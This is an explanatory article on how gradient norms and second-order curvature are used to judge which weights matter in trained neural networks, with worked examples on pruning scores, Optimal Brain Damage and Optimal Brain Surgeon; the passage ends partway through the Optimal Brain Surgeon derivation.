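# Gradient norms and second-order curvature as measures of which parameters matter in trained neural networks

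## Loss, slope, curvature and what it means for a parameter to matter

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or some text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the numbers in that calculation that training can change. Most of them are weights, which multiply a signal as it passes from one unit of the network to the next. The image classifier ResNet-50 has over 23 million parameters and the language model GPT-3 has up to 175 billion, according to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023).

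Nothing in a trained network marks which parameters matter, so since the late 1980s researchers have tried to infer this from two quantities. The gradient is the slope of the network's error at the trained weights, and the curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. Researchers first used these quantities to find weights to delete. They now also help engineers decide which weights can be stored with fewer digits, and help researchers look for where a network keeps a skill or a memorised text.

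### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The loss is the number that training lowers. It measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of data, so the same network has a different loss on different data.

A network with a single weight w might have the loss L(w) = 1.5(w − 2)². The graph is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 2. The slope is the first derivative, 3(w − 2). At w = 3 the slope is 3, so raising w by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Training moves the weight downhill until it reaches w = 2, where the slope is zero and the same step of 0.01 raises the loss by only 0.00015. The curvature is the second derivative, which is 3 everywhere, so the slope changes by 3 for each unit that w moves. A larger curvature would make the bowl narrower.

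With more parameters, there is one slope for each, and the list of slopes is the gradient. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient as a vector, calculated by squaring the slopes, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, a gradient of (3, 4) has norm 5. Researchers compute the norm for a whole network or for one part of it, such as a layer.

Second derivatives need a table, because a slope can change for more than one reason. Consider a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is simply their sum, and suppose the right output is 2. Let the loss be the squared error, (u + v − 2)². Suppose also that training has ended at u = 1 and v = 1, where the loss is zero. The table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is then

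| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 2 |
| v | 2 | 2 |

The diagonal entries are each weight's own curvature. Moving u by one unit changes the slope along u by 2. The off-diagonal entries measure the interaction between weights. Moving v by one unit also changes the slope along u by 2, even though u has not moved. Because of this interaction, the effect of removing both weights is not the sum of the effects of removing each one. Setting either u or v to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1, but setting both to zero raises it to 4, and the extra 2 comes from the off-diagonal entry. If the output were u − v with a right answer of 0, that entry would be −2. Removing either weight alone would still raise the loss to 1, but removing both would leave it at 0.

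The loss also has curvature along directions that mix parameters. For a direction v and Hessian H, lecture slides from the University of Toronto give this curvature as vᵀHv divided by the squared length of v. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that a step along any one of them changes the gradient only along that direction. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries, which always equals the sum of its eigenvalues. In the network that adds its weights, the eigenvalue is 4 for raising u and v together and 0 for raising u while lowering v by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged, so the trace is 4.

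A network with 23 million parameters has a Hessian with more than 500 trillion entries. So in practice, "curvature" nearly always means the Hessian's diagonal, a summary such as its trace, or a substitute that takes less computation, such as the Fisher information, which is computed from gradients.

### Four things that "matters" can mean

Papers on this subject use "important" and "sensitive" loosely to describe four different quantities, and some papers seem to disagree only because they measured different ones.

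In the mildest sense, a parameter matters to the extent that a small change in it changes the loss. The gradient measures this effect directly wherever the slope is not zero. At a minimum, the slope is zero and the effect depends on curvature instead. Rounding weights to fewer digits is roughly this kind of small change, though at very low precision the change is no longer small.

Removing a parameter is a much larger disturbance than the small changes that slope and curvature describe. Its effect is the measured change in loss when that parameter alone is set to zero. In the one-weight network the slope at w = 2 is zero, yet removing the weight raises the loss by 6. Curvature can also mislead if the size of the weight is ignored. The two-weight network also has zero loss at u = 0.1 and v = 1.9, where the Hessian is the same as before and the two weights have equal curvature. Removing u there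 raises the loss by 0.01, while removing v raises it by 3.61. Scores for removal therefore combine a derivative with the weight itself, following the Taylor expansion, the standard way to predict a function's value from its derivatives at a nearby point. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, stress that slope-based and curvature-based predictions are faithful only in a small neighbourhood of the current weights, and deleting many weights at once can leave that neighbourhood.

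A parameter's importance can also be measured by the increase in loss that remains after its removal once the other weights have been retrained. In the earlier example with u = v = 1, deleting u raises the loss to 1, but training v then moves it to 2 and returns the loss to zero. By this measure u does not matter, even though removing it initially raised the loss. Real networks have far more room to compensate in this way. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained about 37,000 models and found that, for all but the smallest networks and datasets, the loss just after removal had almost no correlation with performance after retraining. A score that perfectly predicts the immediate increase in loss could therefore still be a poor guide to which weights to delete if retraining follows.

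Finally, a parameter may matter because it holds a particular skill, such as arithmetic. To support this claim, one has to compare the parameter's effect on the loss for arithmetic data with its effect on the loss for other data. A weight whose removal ruins everything, including arithmetic, is vital but not specific to arithmetic. Gradients also vary with the data. Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured gradient norms in each layer of the small language model TinyLlama for *GRASS*, a method for choosing which layers to train. Layer 20 stood out on commonsense questions and was less prominent on arithmetic. This is evidence about where further training on a task would act most strongly. It doesn't establish where the model already keeps the ability, and Tian and colleagues write that their measure is neither complete nor causal.

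### Pruning, and why anyone uses scores

Pruning sets a chosen share of a network's weights to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so at 90 per cent sparsity one weight in ten remains. Cheng and colleagues distinguish unstructured pruning, which removes single weights anywhere in the network, from structured pruning, which removes whole units such as filters, attention heads or layers. Unstructured pruning scatters zeros through the weight matrices, which doesn't make the network run faster on ordinary hardware, while structured pruning produces a smaller network of regular shape that runs faster on any machine.

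The most direct way to measure how much removing a weight changes the loss is to delete it, run the network over the data, record the loss, and restore the weight before moving on to the next. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) note in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* that this requires a separate evaluation for every parameter. At one second per evaluation, it would take about nine months for ResNet-50 and about 5,500 years for GPT-3.

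Even that would show only how much each single deletion raises the loss, and pruning deletes many weights together. Because weights interact, the best set to delete may not be the weights that raise the loss least when deleted one at a time. Finding the best set for certain requires testing every subset. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of VGG-16, an older image classifier with 4,224 feature maps. A feature map is the output of one filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. The number of subsets is 2 to the power 4,224, which has 1,272 digits.

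The usual alternative to trying every combination is a greedy search, which deletes the unit whose removal raises the loss least, measures the remaining units again, and repeats. In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues checked how much this loses by trying every combination of the 16 filters in the first layer of a small network. When only a few filters were removed, the best combinations were not much better than the greedy choice. This is reassuring for a layer of that size, but it is weak evidence about deleting half the weights of a large model.

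For a few thousand units, it is still feasible to remove each one and measure the change in loss, which the literature calls the "oracle". In their 2016 work, Molchanov and colleagues trained VGG-16 further to recognise 200 species of bird, then deleted each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn. Some deletions lowered the loss, so units can be ranked either by the signed change or by its absolute size. Ranking by absolute size preserved accuracy better when the team deleted many maps in sequence, apparently because large individual changes together make the network unstable, even when each one alone lowers the loss.

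For single weights in a large network, researchers use an importance score, which estimates how much a parameter matters without deleting it. The first-order score is the absolute value of the gradient times the weight. Training already computes the gradient for every parameter in one backward pass through the network, so this score takes almost no extra computation. The diagonal curvature score, from Optimal Brain Damage, is half the parameter's own curvature times its squared weight. In the two-weight network, this score is exactly right for single deletions, giving ½ × 2 × 1² = 1.

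### Comparing a score with the truth

To judge a score, one needs removal costs for at least some parameters and a way to compare two lists. The units seldom match, and pruning needs only an ordering, so most studies compare ranks. Suppose four parameters have these values:

| Parameter | Removal cost | Rank by cost | Score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| b | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
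| c | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences between each parameter's two ranks, which here are 0, −1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2. The formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (N(N² − 1)), where N is the number of parameters, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's rank correlation compares pairs of parameters. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the same order in both lists and one, b and c, is not, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both measures run from −1, for opposite orders, through 0, for no relation, to 1, for identical orders. Feng and colleagues accept a Kendall value of 0.2 as the minimum sign that a criterion works, which means that 60 per cent of pairs agree, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

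A rank correlation treats all swaps of neighbours in the ranking equally, but some matter more for pruning than others. Suppose we want to delete two of the four parameters. If the parameters don't interact, the score in the table would delete b and d and raise the loss by 6, while deleting c and d would raise it by only 3. A score that swapped a and b instead would have the same correlation of 0.8, but would correctly delete c and d. Pruning depends on the ordering near the cutoff, which can be poor even when the correlation over all parameters is high.

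### From single weights to filters and layers

Structured pruning needs a score for a whole filter. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues compared two natural ways to build one from the gradient g and value w of each weight. The first adds the products g × w over the filter and squares the total, while the second squares each product before adding.

Suppose a filter has two weights whose products with their gradients are 3 and −3. Squaring the total gives 0, while adding the squares gives 18. The slope predicts no change in loss from deleting the whole filter, because the two effects cancel. Molchanov and colleagues found that for large groups the squared total had a very low correlation with measured importance, even though it should in theory be the better score. They attributed this to average gradients tending towards zero as training converges, which leaves the sum with little information.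 For filter weights they settled on adding the squares.

Adding scores ignores interactions. *OrthoReg* (2020), a paper on pruning image networks, argues that methods which add up the scores of single filters treat the filters as independent, although filters within a layer are highly correlated. If two filters do the same job, each may look dispensable because the other remains, but deleting both can harm the network.

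A layer's gradient norm depends partly on how many weights the layer has. If every entry of the gradient is about 0.01, the norm is about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 for a layer with 10,000 weights and about 10 for a layer with a million, although no single weight in the larger layer is more sensitive. Tian and colleagues correct for this by dividing the norm by the square root of the number of parameters, then averaging over training steps.

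The growth is a tendency, since entries may change size as a layer widens. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), a theoretical study of very wide networks, derives square-root growth for the norm of a layer's update, which is the step the training algorithm takes rather than the raw gradient. For gradients, the starting values of the weights affect the growth. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the language model OLMo 2, shows that gradient norms at the start of training rise with the square root of the network's width under that model's starting values, but not under those of the previous OLMo model.

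*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proved that gradient times weight, by contrast, has the same total in every layer of a simple network when it is summed with its signs kept. Consider a network without additive constants whose units pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones. Increasing all the weights in any one layer by 1 per cent increases the output by 1 per cent, so the effect on the loss is the same whichever layer is changed. That effect is 1 per cent of the layer's total, so the totals must be equal. The average per weight is therefore smaller in larger layers. A layer with 10,000 weights has a hundredth of the average of a layer with 100.

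So a large layer can rank first by gradient norm while its weights rank last by first-order score. Tanaka and colleagues saw the effect of this in untrained networks, where gradient-based methods that ranked all weights in one list cut the largest layer most heavily. At high sparsity, they deleted it entirely, leaving a network that could not learn. It is less clear how far this applies to trained networks. Where training has brought the gradient close to zero, the shared total is also close to zero and constrains little. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruning in network-intrusion detectors, adds that the argument changes when a network contains normalisation layers, which rescale signals and are present in most modern networks.

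The common remedy is to rescale scores within each layer before comparing them across layers. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) uses gradient scores to decide which weights of a language model to protect during further training. It rescales each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1, because a single global ranking would favour layers whose gradients are naturally large. For the bird classifier in the 2016 study by Molchanov and colleagues, rescaling a first-order score computed on feature maps raised its rank correlation with the measured effect of removing each map from 0.14 to 0.73 across all layers. But rescaling also discards any real difference between layers. If one layer is nearly useless and another is vital, the top weight in each still gets the same score.

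## What the gradient reveals about a parameter and what it misses

Removing a weight sets it to zero, and the slope of the loss can change a lot between the weight's current value and zero. The error in using the gradient to estimate the effect of removal therefore depends on the curvature and on the size of the weight.

### Predicting the cost of removing one weight

Suppose a weight has value w, gradient g and curvature h, and we move it by a step s. The slope is g at the start of the step. It changes by h for each unit of movement, so at the end it is about g + hs, and the average slope along the way is g + ½hs. Multiplying this average by the step gives

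change in loss ≈ gs + ½hs²

This is the second-order Taylor expansion for a single weight. Removal is a step of s = −w, so

removal cost ≈ −gw + ½hw²

The absolute value of the slope term, |gw|, is the first-order score, and the curvature term, ½hw², is the diagonal curvature score. *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs* (Persand, Anderson and Gregg, 2019) lists each term, and the two together, as separate ways to score parts of an image network. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) writes the expansion for all the weights at once, which adds a term for every pair of weights.

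The formula is exact when the loss is a parabola, as it was for the one-weight network with loss 1.5(w − 2)². At w = 3 the slope and the curvature are both 3, so the formula gives −9 + 13.5 = 4.5. Setting w to zero does raise the loss by 4.5, from 1.5 to 6. The slope term alone gives a fall of 9, which is impossible because the loss starts at 1.5 and cannot go below zero.

The slope term accurately estimates the effect of removing a weight only when it is much larger than the curvature term. This means |gw| must be much larger than ½hw², so |w| must be well below 2|g|/h. At w = 0.1 in the same network, the gradient is −5.7 and this limit is 3.8, so the weight is far below it. The slope term gives a loss increase of 0.57, close to the true 0.585. At w = 4, the weight is exactly at the limit. Its first-order score is 24, but removing it leaves the loss unchanged because w = 0 and w = 4 have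 the same loss on opposite sides of the minimum.

For a parabola, g/h is the distance from the weight to the minimum. The slope term therefore works for weights much closer to zero than to the minimum. Training moves weights towards the minimum, so a well-trained weight of appreciable size is usually much closer to the minimum than to zero.

### Gradient norms and skeletonization

A gradient norm does not include the weight's value, w. Two weights with gradients of 0.1 add the same amount to the norm, even if one has the value 0.01 and the other has the value 2. Removing the second weight changes its value by 200 times as much, so the first-order scores are 0.001 for the first weight and 0.2 for the second. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) scores groups of language-model weights by their mean squared gradient, among other measures, and notes that this score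 does not depend on weight magnitude. The score makes sense for comparing equal small changes to every weight, but it is an odd choice for deciding which weights to remove.

The first-order score goes back to *Skeletonization* by Mozer and Smolensky (1989). They defined a unit's relevance as the increase in error when the unit is removed. To estimate this without removing each unit in turn, they multiplied each unit's output by a number α. The unit works normally at α = 1 and has no effect at α = 0. Their estimate is the negative of the derivative of the error with respect to α, evaluated at α = 1.

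The derivative can be calculated without changing the gate, in much the same way as an ordinary backward pass. At α = 1, it equals the sum of gradient times weight, g × w, over the unit's outgoing weights, because multiplying the unit's output by α has the same effect as multiplying all those weights by α. *Rethinking Weight Decay For Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2020) traces pruning by gradient magnitude to Mozer and Smolensky's paper and Le Cun's work, but Mozer and Smolensky's derivative already includes the weights.

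One of their tests used a network with four inputs, of which only the first, A, was necessary. The other inputs were correlated with the right answer to different degrees, and training gave two of them sizeable weights of 1.23 and 0.83, compared with 3.15 for A. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for A and within 0.03 of zero for the rest. The estimates correctly showed that only A mattered, although its true relevance was 5.36, more than ten times the estimate. In another test, the team trained a network to classify trains by seven features and then trimmed its inputs to two. The remaining two were sufficient for the task in all 100 runs, while random trimming would have left a sufficient pair in 9.5 per cent.

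Mozer and Smolensky also found a case in which the method failed. They trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with one exception among 16 inputs. One unit handled the rule and the other handled the exception. With squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, so the exception unit wrongly ranked higher. The slope of squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target. The network learned the exception last, so the exceptional input still had the largest error and dominated the estimate. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained with squared error but computed relevance from absolute error, whose slope does not shrink. The estimates became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

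### An example in which the gradient reverses the order

Consider two weights, a and b, that do not interact. The loss is

L = 5(a − 1)² + 0.05(b − 1)²

so both minima are at 1, and the curvatures are 10 and 0.1. Training has brought a almost to its minimum, at 1.001, and has left b further away, at 1.5. The gradient of each weight is its curvature times its distance from the minimum: 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 for a, and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for b.

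| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.001 | 1.5 |
| Curvature | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| First-order score | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| Diagonal curvature score | 5.010 | 0.1125 |
| True removal cost | 5.000 | 0.0375 |

Setting a to zero raises the loss by 5.000, about 133 times the 0.0375 increase from setting b to zero, but both the raw gradient and the first-order score rank b above a. The slope terms also have the wrong sign for predicting these increases. Both gradients are positive, which suggests that lowering either weight would reduce the loss. That is true only until the weight reaches 1, and removal takes it to zero.

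Adding the curvature term gives the correct increase in loss for both weights: −0.010 + 5.010 = 5.000 for a, and −0.075 + 0.1125 = 0.0375 for b. The match is exact because this loss is a parabola in each weight. In a real network, higher-order terms would introduce some error. The curvature term alone ranks the two weights correctly but overestimates the increase for b by a factor of three, because b is still some way from its minimum.

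The limit 2|g|/h is 0.002 for a, about 1/500 of the weight. For b the limit is 1, and the weight is 1.5 times that. *Regularization-based Pruning of Irrelevant Weights in Deep Neural Architectures* (2022) argues that a small derivative indicates that even a large change in a weight will not change the loss much. Weight a is a counterexample. Its derivative is small because training has brought it close to the value that minimizes the loss, and the loss rises steeply on either side.

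### Zero gradients at a minimum

If training moves a and b to the minimum, both gradients become zero, as do the gradient norm and both first-order scores. Yet removing a would increase the loss by 5, and removing b would increase it by 0.05. Every parameter has a gradient of zero at a minimum of any smooth loss, so no ranking based on the average gradient can distinguish an important weight from a useless one.

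The same thing happens example by example in classifiers. Most train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probability on the correct answer. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) gives the slope of this loss with respect to each of the network's final scores as the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.999, the slope for that class's score is only about 0.001 in size. A weight that keeps thousands of examples correct can therefore have a tiny gradient, as the rule unit did in the skeletonization test.

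Le Cun and colleagues dropped the slope term for this reason and kept only the curvature term. They assumed that pruning starts after training has converged. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), a training method for networks that are to be pruned, makes the same assumption in one of its scores. The assumption is often wrong. Laurent and colleagues point out that engineers commonly stop training early, or switch off random units during training, to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, and that there is no reason to expect a zero gradient in either case. Persand and colleagues rarely saw zero gradients in the image networks they pruned. Keeping the slope term improved their results with some approximations of the curvature, and for some networks it gave the best score of all.

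One measure of damage always has a slope term of zero. *CoCurve* (2026), a method for pruning language models, measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities diverge from the intact model's. This divergence is zero when nothing has been removed, and it cannot be negative. The intact model is therefore at a minimum of the measure even if it was poorly trained, and curvature is the first term that provides any information.

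Large language models raise a different difficulty, because their gradient norms do not approach zero even near a minimum (Defazio, 2025, *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*). Training usually uses each piece of text only once or a few times, and the next word is often unpredictable. Each training step also uses a small batch of text, so noise dominates the gradient for that step. The average gradient over all the text may be close to zero while the norm for each batch is large. Averaging the squared gradients keeps some information that cancels in the plain average, and curvature estimates based on the Fisher information use such averages.

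### Weight decay turns the first-order score into weight size

Most training runs include weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In its simplest form, training lowers the loss on the data plus a penalty of ½λw² for each weight, where λ is the strength of the decay. Training then stops where the slope of the total is zero. The slope of the penalty is λw, so

g + λw = 0, and therefore g = −λw

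Here g is the gradient of the data loss, the gradient used in importance scores. It is no longer zero, but its size now depends only on the weight, so the first-order score becomes |gw| = λw². Since λ is the same for every weight, this gives the same ranking as sorting the weights by magnitude, which doesn't require a backward pass.

*Understanding and Scheduling Weight Decay* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) derives where the weights settle under weight decay when the loss is quadratic. For a single weight with curvature h, a minimum at m and decay strength λ, the final value is hm/(h + λ). Decay therefore shrinks weights with low curvature by the largest fraction. With λ = 0.1, a weight with curvature 10 loses 1 per cent of its value, while one with curvature 0.1 loses half. Magnitude therefore carries some information about curvature after training with decay, which may be part of the reason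 why magnitude often works as a score despite being crude.

Weight decay does not make the first-order ranking reliable. Suppose the decay coefficient is 0.1, and the loss has curvature 10 and a minimum at 1 for one weight, and curvature 0.1 and a minimum at 4 for another. Training settles the weights at 0.99 and 2. Their first-order scores are 0.098 and 0.4, so the second weight ranks higher, but removing the first raises the loss (excluding the decay penalty) by 5.0, while removing the second raises it by only 0.6.

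The result g = −λw assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common training algorithm for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size and applies weight decay separately. The same argument then gives a data gradient of roughly −λ times that usual size times w. The score is therefore roughly proportional to the squared weight times the usual size of its gradient, so it still contains some information from the data.

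Layers followed by normalisation are another exception. Normalisation rescales a layer's output to a standard size, so doubling all the layer's weights doesn't change the normalised output. Because scaling the weights together leaves the loss unchanged, the sum of g × w over the layer must be zero. If every gradient were −λw, that sum would be −λ times the sum of the squared weights, which is zero only if every weight is zero.

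Such a layer reaches a moving balance instead. Each gradient step makes the layer's weight vector slightly longer, and decay makes it shorter. Defazio, building on earlier work by Van Laarhoven, shows that the two effects cancel when

gradient norm / weight norm = √(2λ/γ)

where γ is the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. In a test on ResNet-50, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, the formula gives about 0.045. The layers started with different ratios and soon converged on this value. At that point, two normalised layers with equal weight norms have equal gradient norms, whatever each contributes to the output.

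Training settings can also change the gradient norm directly. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the formula then gives a higher ratio. Defazio saw the gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter language model more than double late in training. A version of AdamW with corrected weight decay largely removed the increase and reached a lower loss. The formula fits language models only loosely, because their normalisation layers do not directly follow each weight matrix. But *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports a sharp late rise in gradient norms with a large weight decay of 0.5. A high norm at the end of such a run may reflect the weight decay and learning rate more than the layer.

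### Rescaling a unit changes its gradients but not the network

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and additive constant by 10, its output becomes ten times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general form of this rule, in which every hidden unit can have its own scaling factor.

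Suppose a network has one such unit and outputs u × ReLU(w × x). The input x is 1, the target is 0.8 and the loss is half the squared error. The two settings of u and w below both give an output of 1.

| | w = 1, u = 1 | w = 10, u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of w | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Gradient of u | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gradient norm | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| Curvature of w | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature of u | 1 | 100 |
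| First-order score of each weight | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Diagonal curvature score of each weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True removal cost of each weight | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Rescaling makes the gradient norm seven times larger, and the two gradients, which were equal, now differ by a factor of a hundred. The importance of each weight is unchanged, since removing either one still sets the output to zero. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) derives the general rule that scaling a weight up by some factor scales its gradient down by the same factor. Gradient times weight therefore stays fixed.

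Raw curvature is even more sensitive to the choice of scale, because it changes with the square of the scaling factor, as *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) notes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves that rescaling can make the largest curvature of a simple ReLU network arbitrarily large, provided the curvature at the minimum is not zero in every direction. The paper argues against the belief that networks at flat minima perform better on new data, but its proof applies equally to ranking weights by curvature alone. Rescaling does not change the diagonal curvature score, which multiplies curvature by the squared weight, because its effects on the two cancel.

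Weight decay limits how far a real network can drift in this way. It favours the equivalent setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is w = u = 1 in the example. But the scale then depends on the penalty, and on the starting weights if training ends early.

Weights that feed a normalisation layer can also be rescaled without changing the function. *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training* (2021) uses the rule that halving such weights doubles their gradient, so the product of gradient and weight again stays the same. The product can still be inaccurate, even though rescaling doesn't affect it. In the earlier example with a and b, the first-order score gave the wrong order without any rescaling.

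### Where the gradient is useful

For a small enough change in a weight, the gradient predicts the change in loss well. If we shrink b from the earlier example by 1 per cent, the slope predicts a fall in loss of 0.00075, and the true fall is only 1.5 per cent smaller. The change has to be well below 2|g|/h, which varies from weight to weight. For a, a 1 per cent change is too large, as the slope predicts a fall of 0.0001 but the loss rises by 0.0004.

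The gradient is also quick to compute. In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018), the second-order scores took six to seven times as long as the single backward pass that the gradient needs. That is manageable for a small network, and some approximations to the curvature are faster. For a very large model, researchers may still choose which scores to compute based on the difference in time.

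A rough score that is quick to compute is useful for choosing what to measure directly. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of neurons in medical language models, uses the slope to shortlist neurons, then runs the model with each candidate's weights changed. These measurements include curvature and all higher-order effects. If curvature is large, the shortlist has to be longer to include the same neurons, but the reported values stay correct.

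Gradients can have an advantage over weight magnitude because they depend on the data. *Data-dependent Pruning to find the Winning Lottery Ticket* (2020) gives the example of a ReLU unit that never becomes active. Its weights have zero gradient on every input, and removing them is harmless on that data, however large they are. When a weight is at its minimum, by contrast, the gradients from different examples may be large but cancel in the average.

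The gradient vanishes only for the loss that training has minimised. Pruning without retraining moves the network away from its minimum, so the gradient becomes informative after the first round of deletions, as Laurent and colleagues point out. New data also make the gradient informative. *GradPruner* (2026) prunes a language model for a specialised task using gradients from the very start of training on that task. The loss dropped sharply in the first 1 per cent of training steps, and the layers that appeared important then were largely the same as those that appeared important after the full run.

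Other papers use new data to look for the weights behind a particular behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) selects language-model weights to prune by computing −gw on a chosen set of examples. The scores add across weights, which makes it easier to choose a large set, but the sum leaves out interactions between the weights.

The size of a weight still matters on new data. Suppose a weight is 1, and on the new data the loss has curvature 10 and its minimum at 1.2. The gradient is −2, so the slope term gives an increase in loss of 2 when the weight is removed. The actual increase is 7, and the curvature term accounts for the other 5.

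## Importance scores built from curvature and their limits

Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, two methods from the early 1990s, use curvature to score the importance of each weight. Optimal Brain Damage computes the score with all other weights held fixed, while Optimal Brain Surgeon lets them adjust to the weight's removal.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten digits. It had about 100,000 connections, but many shared weights, which left 2,578 free parameters. Even a network of this size has a Hessian with more than six million entries, so they made three simplifying assumptions. They assumed that training had converged, which removes the slope term; that weights don't interact, so deleting several raises the loss by the sum of their separate effects; and that the loss is close to quadratic, which removes the third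 and higher derivatives.

The diagonal curvature score of a parameter is ½hw², where w is the parameter's value and h is its diagonal entry in the Hessian. Computing h for every parameter takes one extra backward pass, which requires about as much computation as the gradient.

The procedure starts with a network trained to a reasonable solution. It then computes the curvatures and scores, deletes some of the lowest-scoring parameters by fixing them at zero, retrains the network, and repeats these steps.

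On the digit network, deleting parameters by this score raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights. Random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. Le Cun and colleagues also compared the actual loss with the sum of the deleted parameters' scores. The two agreed well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30 per cent of the network, after which the actual loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to interactions between parameters, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to higher derivatives, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

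Retraining made it possible to delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60 per cent, with almost no change in performance on the training or test data. The score had stopped predicting the loss long before 60 per cent, so the gain over the 30 per cent deleted without retraining reflects how well the remaining weights compensate.

The scores were also useful for redesigning a network by hand. In a chart of the scores for an earlier version with 10,000 parameters, several large groups of parameters seemed expendable, so the team removed the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by half on the test data, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits. Such a result can't be predicted from a score based on the loss, because the loss doesn't measure the number of mistakes.

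### Two weights that interact

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of two inputs that tend to rise and fall together. Both weights are 1, training has reached the minimum, and the Hessian is

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second weight | 0.9 | 1 |

If the first weight moves by s and the second by t, the loss rises by

½s² + ½t² + 0.9st

The diagonal score of each weight is ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5, which is the correct rise in loss when one weight is removed and the other stays at 1. The loss rises less if the other weight can adjust, because the inputs are so alike that one can largely replace the other. With s = −1, the slope along the second weight is t − 0.9, which is zero at t = 0.9. The second weight therefore moves from 1 to 1.9, and the loss rises by only 0.5 + 0.405 − 0.81 = 0.095.

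Removing both weights means s = t = −1, and the loss rises by 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.9, while the diagonal scores add up to only 1.0. If the interaction is −0.9 instead, removing either weight alone raises the loss by the same amount as before, but removing both raises it by just 0.1.

| | Interaction 0.9 | Interaction −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal score of each weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of removing one, other fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
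| Cost of removing one, other adjusts | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| New value of the surviving weight | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Sum of both diagonal scores | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost of removing both | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Scores also become outdated after a deletion. The remaining parameter's diagonal score was 0.5 before the deletion. With the positive interaction, the parameter grows to 1.9 and its score rises to 1.805. With the negative interaction, it shrinks to 0.1 and its score falls to 0.005. A method that computes all the scores once and deletes parameters in order from the lowest score would miss this change.

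Some methods choose weights in groups because the effects of removing them can cancel. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) look for such groups using a shortcut instead of searching every possible set. Their selections outperformed those of other methods at high sparsity. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) starts from the same formulation and argues that balancing weights against one another should allow more of them to be removed.

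### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, generalised the adjustment in this example to any number of weights. They still assumed a quadratic loss and a converged network, but allowed weights to interact.

Let d be the list of changes to all the weights. The aim is to find the d that raises the loss, ½dᵀHd, by the least while setting weight q to zero, so that d_q = −w_q. At the best adjustment, the slope along every other weight must be zero, because otherwise moving that weight would lower the loss further. The vector of slopes is Hd, so Hd can have only one non-zero entry, in position q. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, shows that d must be a multiple of column q of H⁻¹. The requirement that d_q = −w_q fixes the multiple, and the update is

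d = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

Substituting this into ½dᵀHd gives the score

w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

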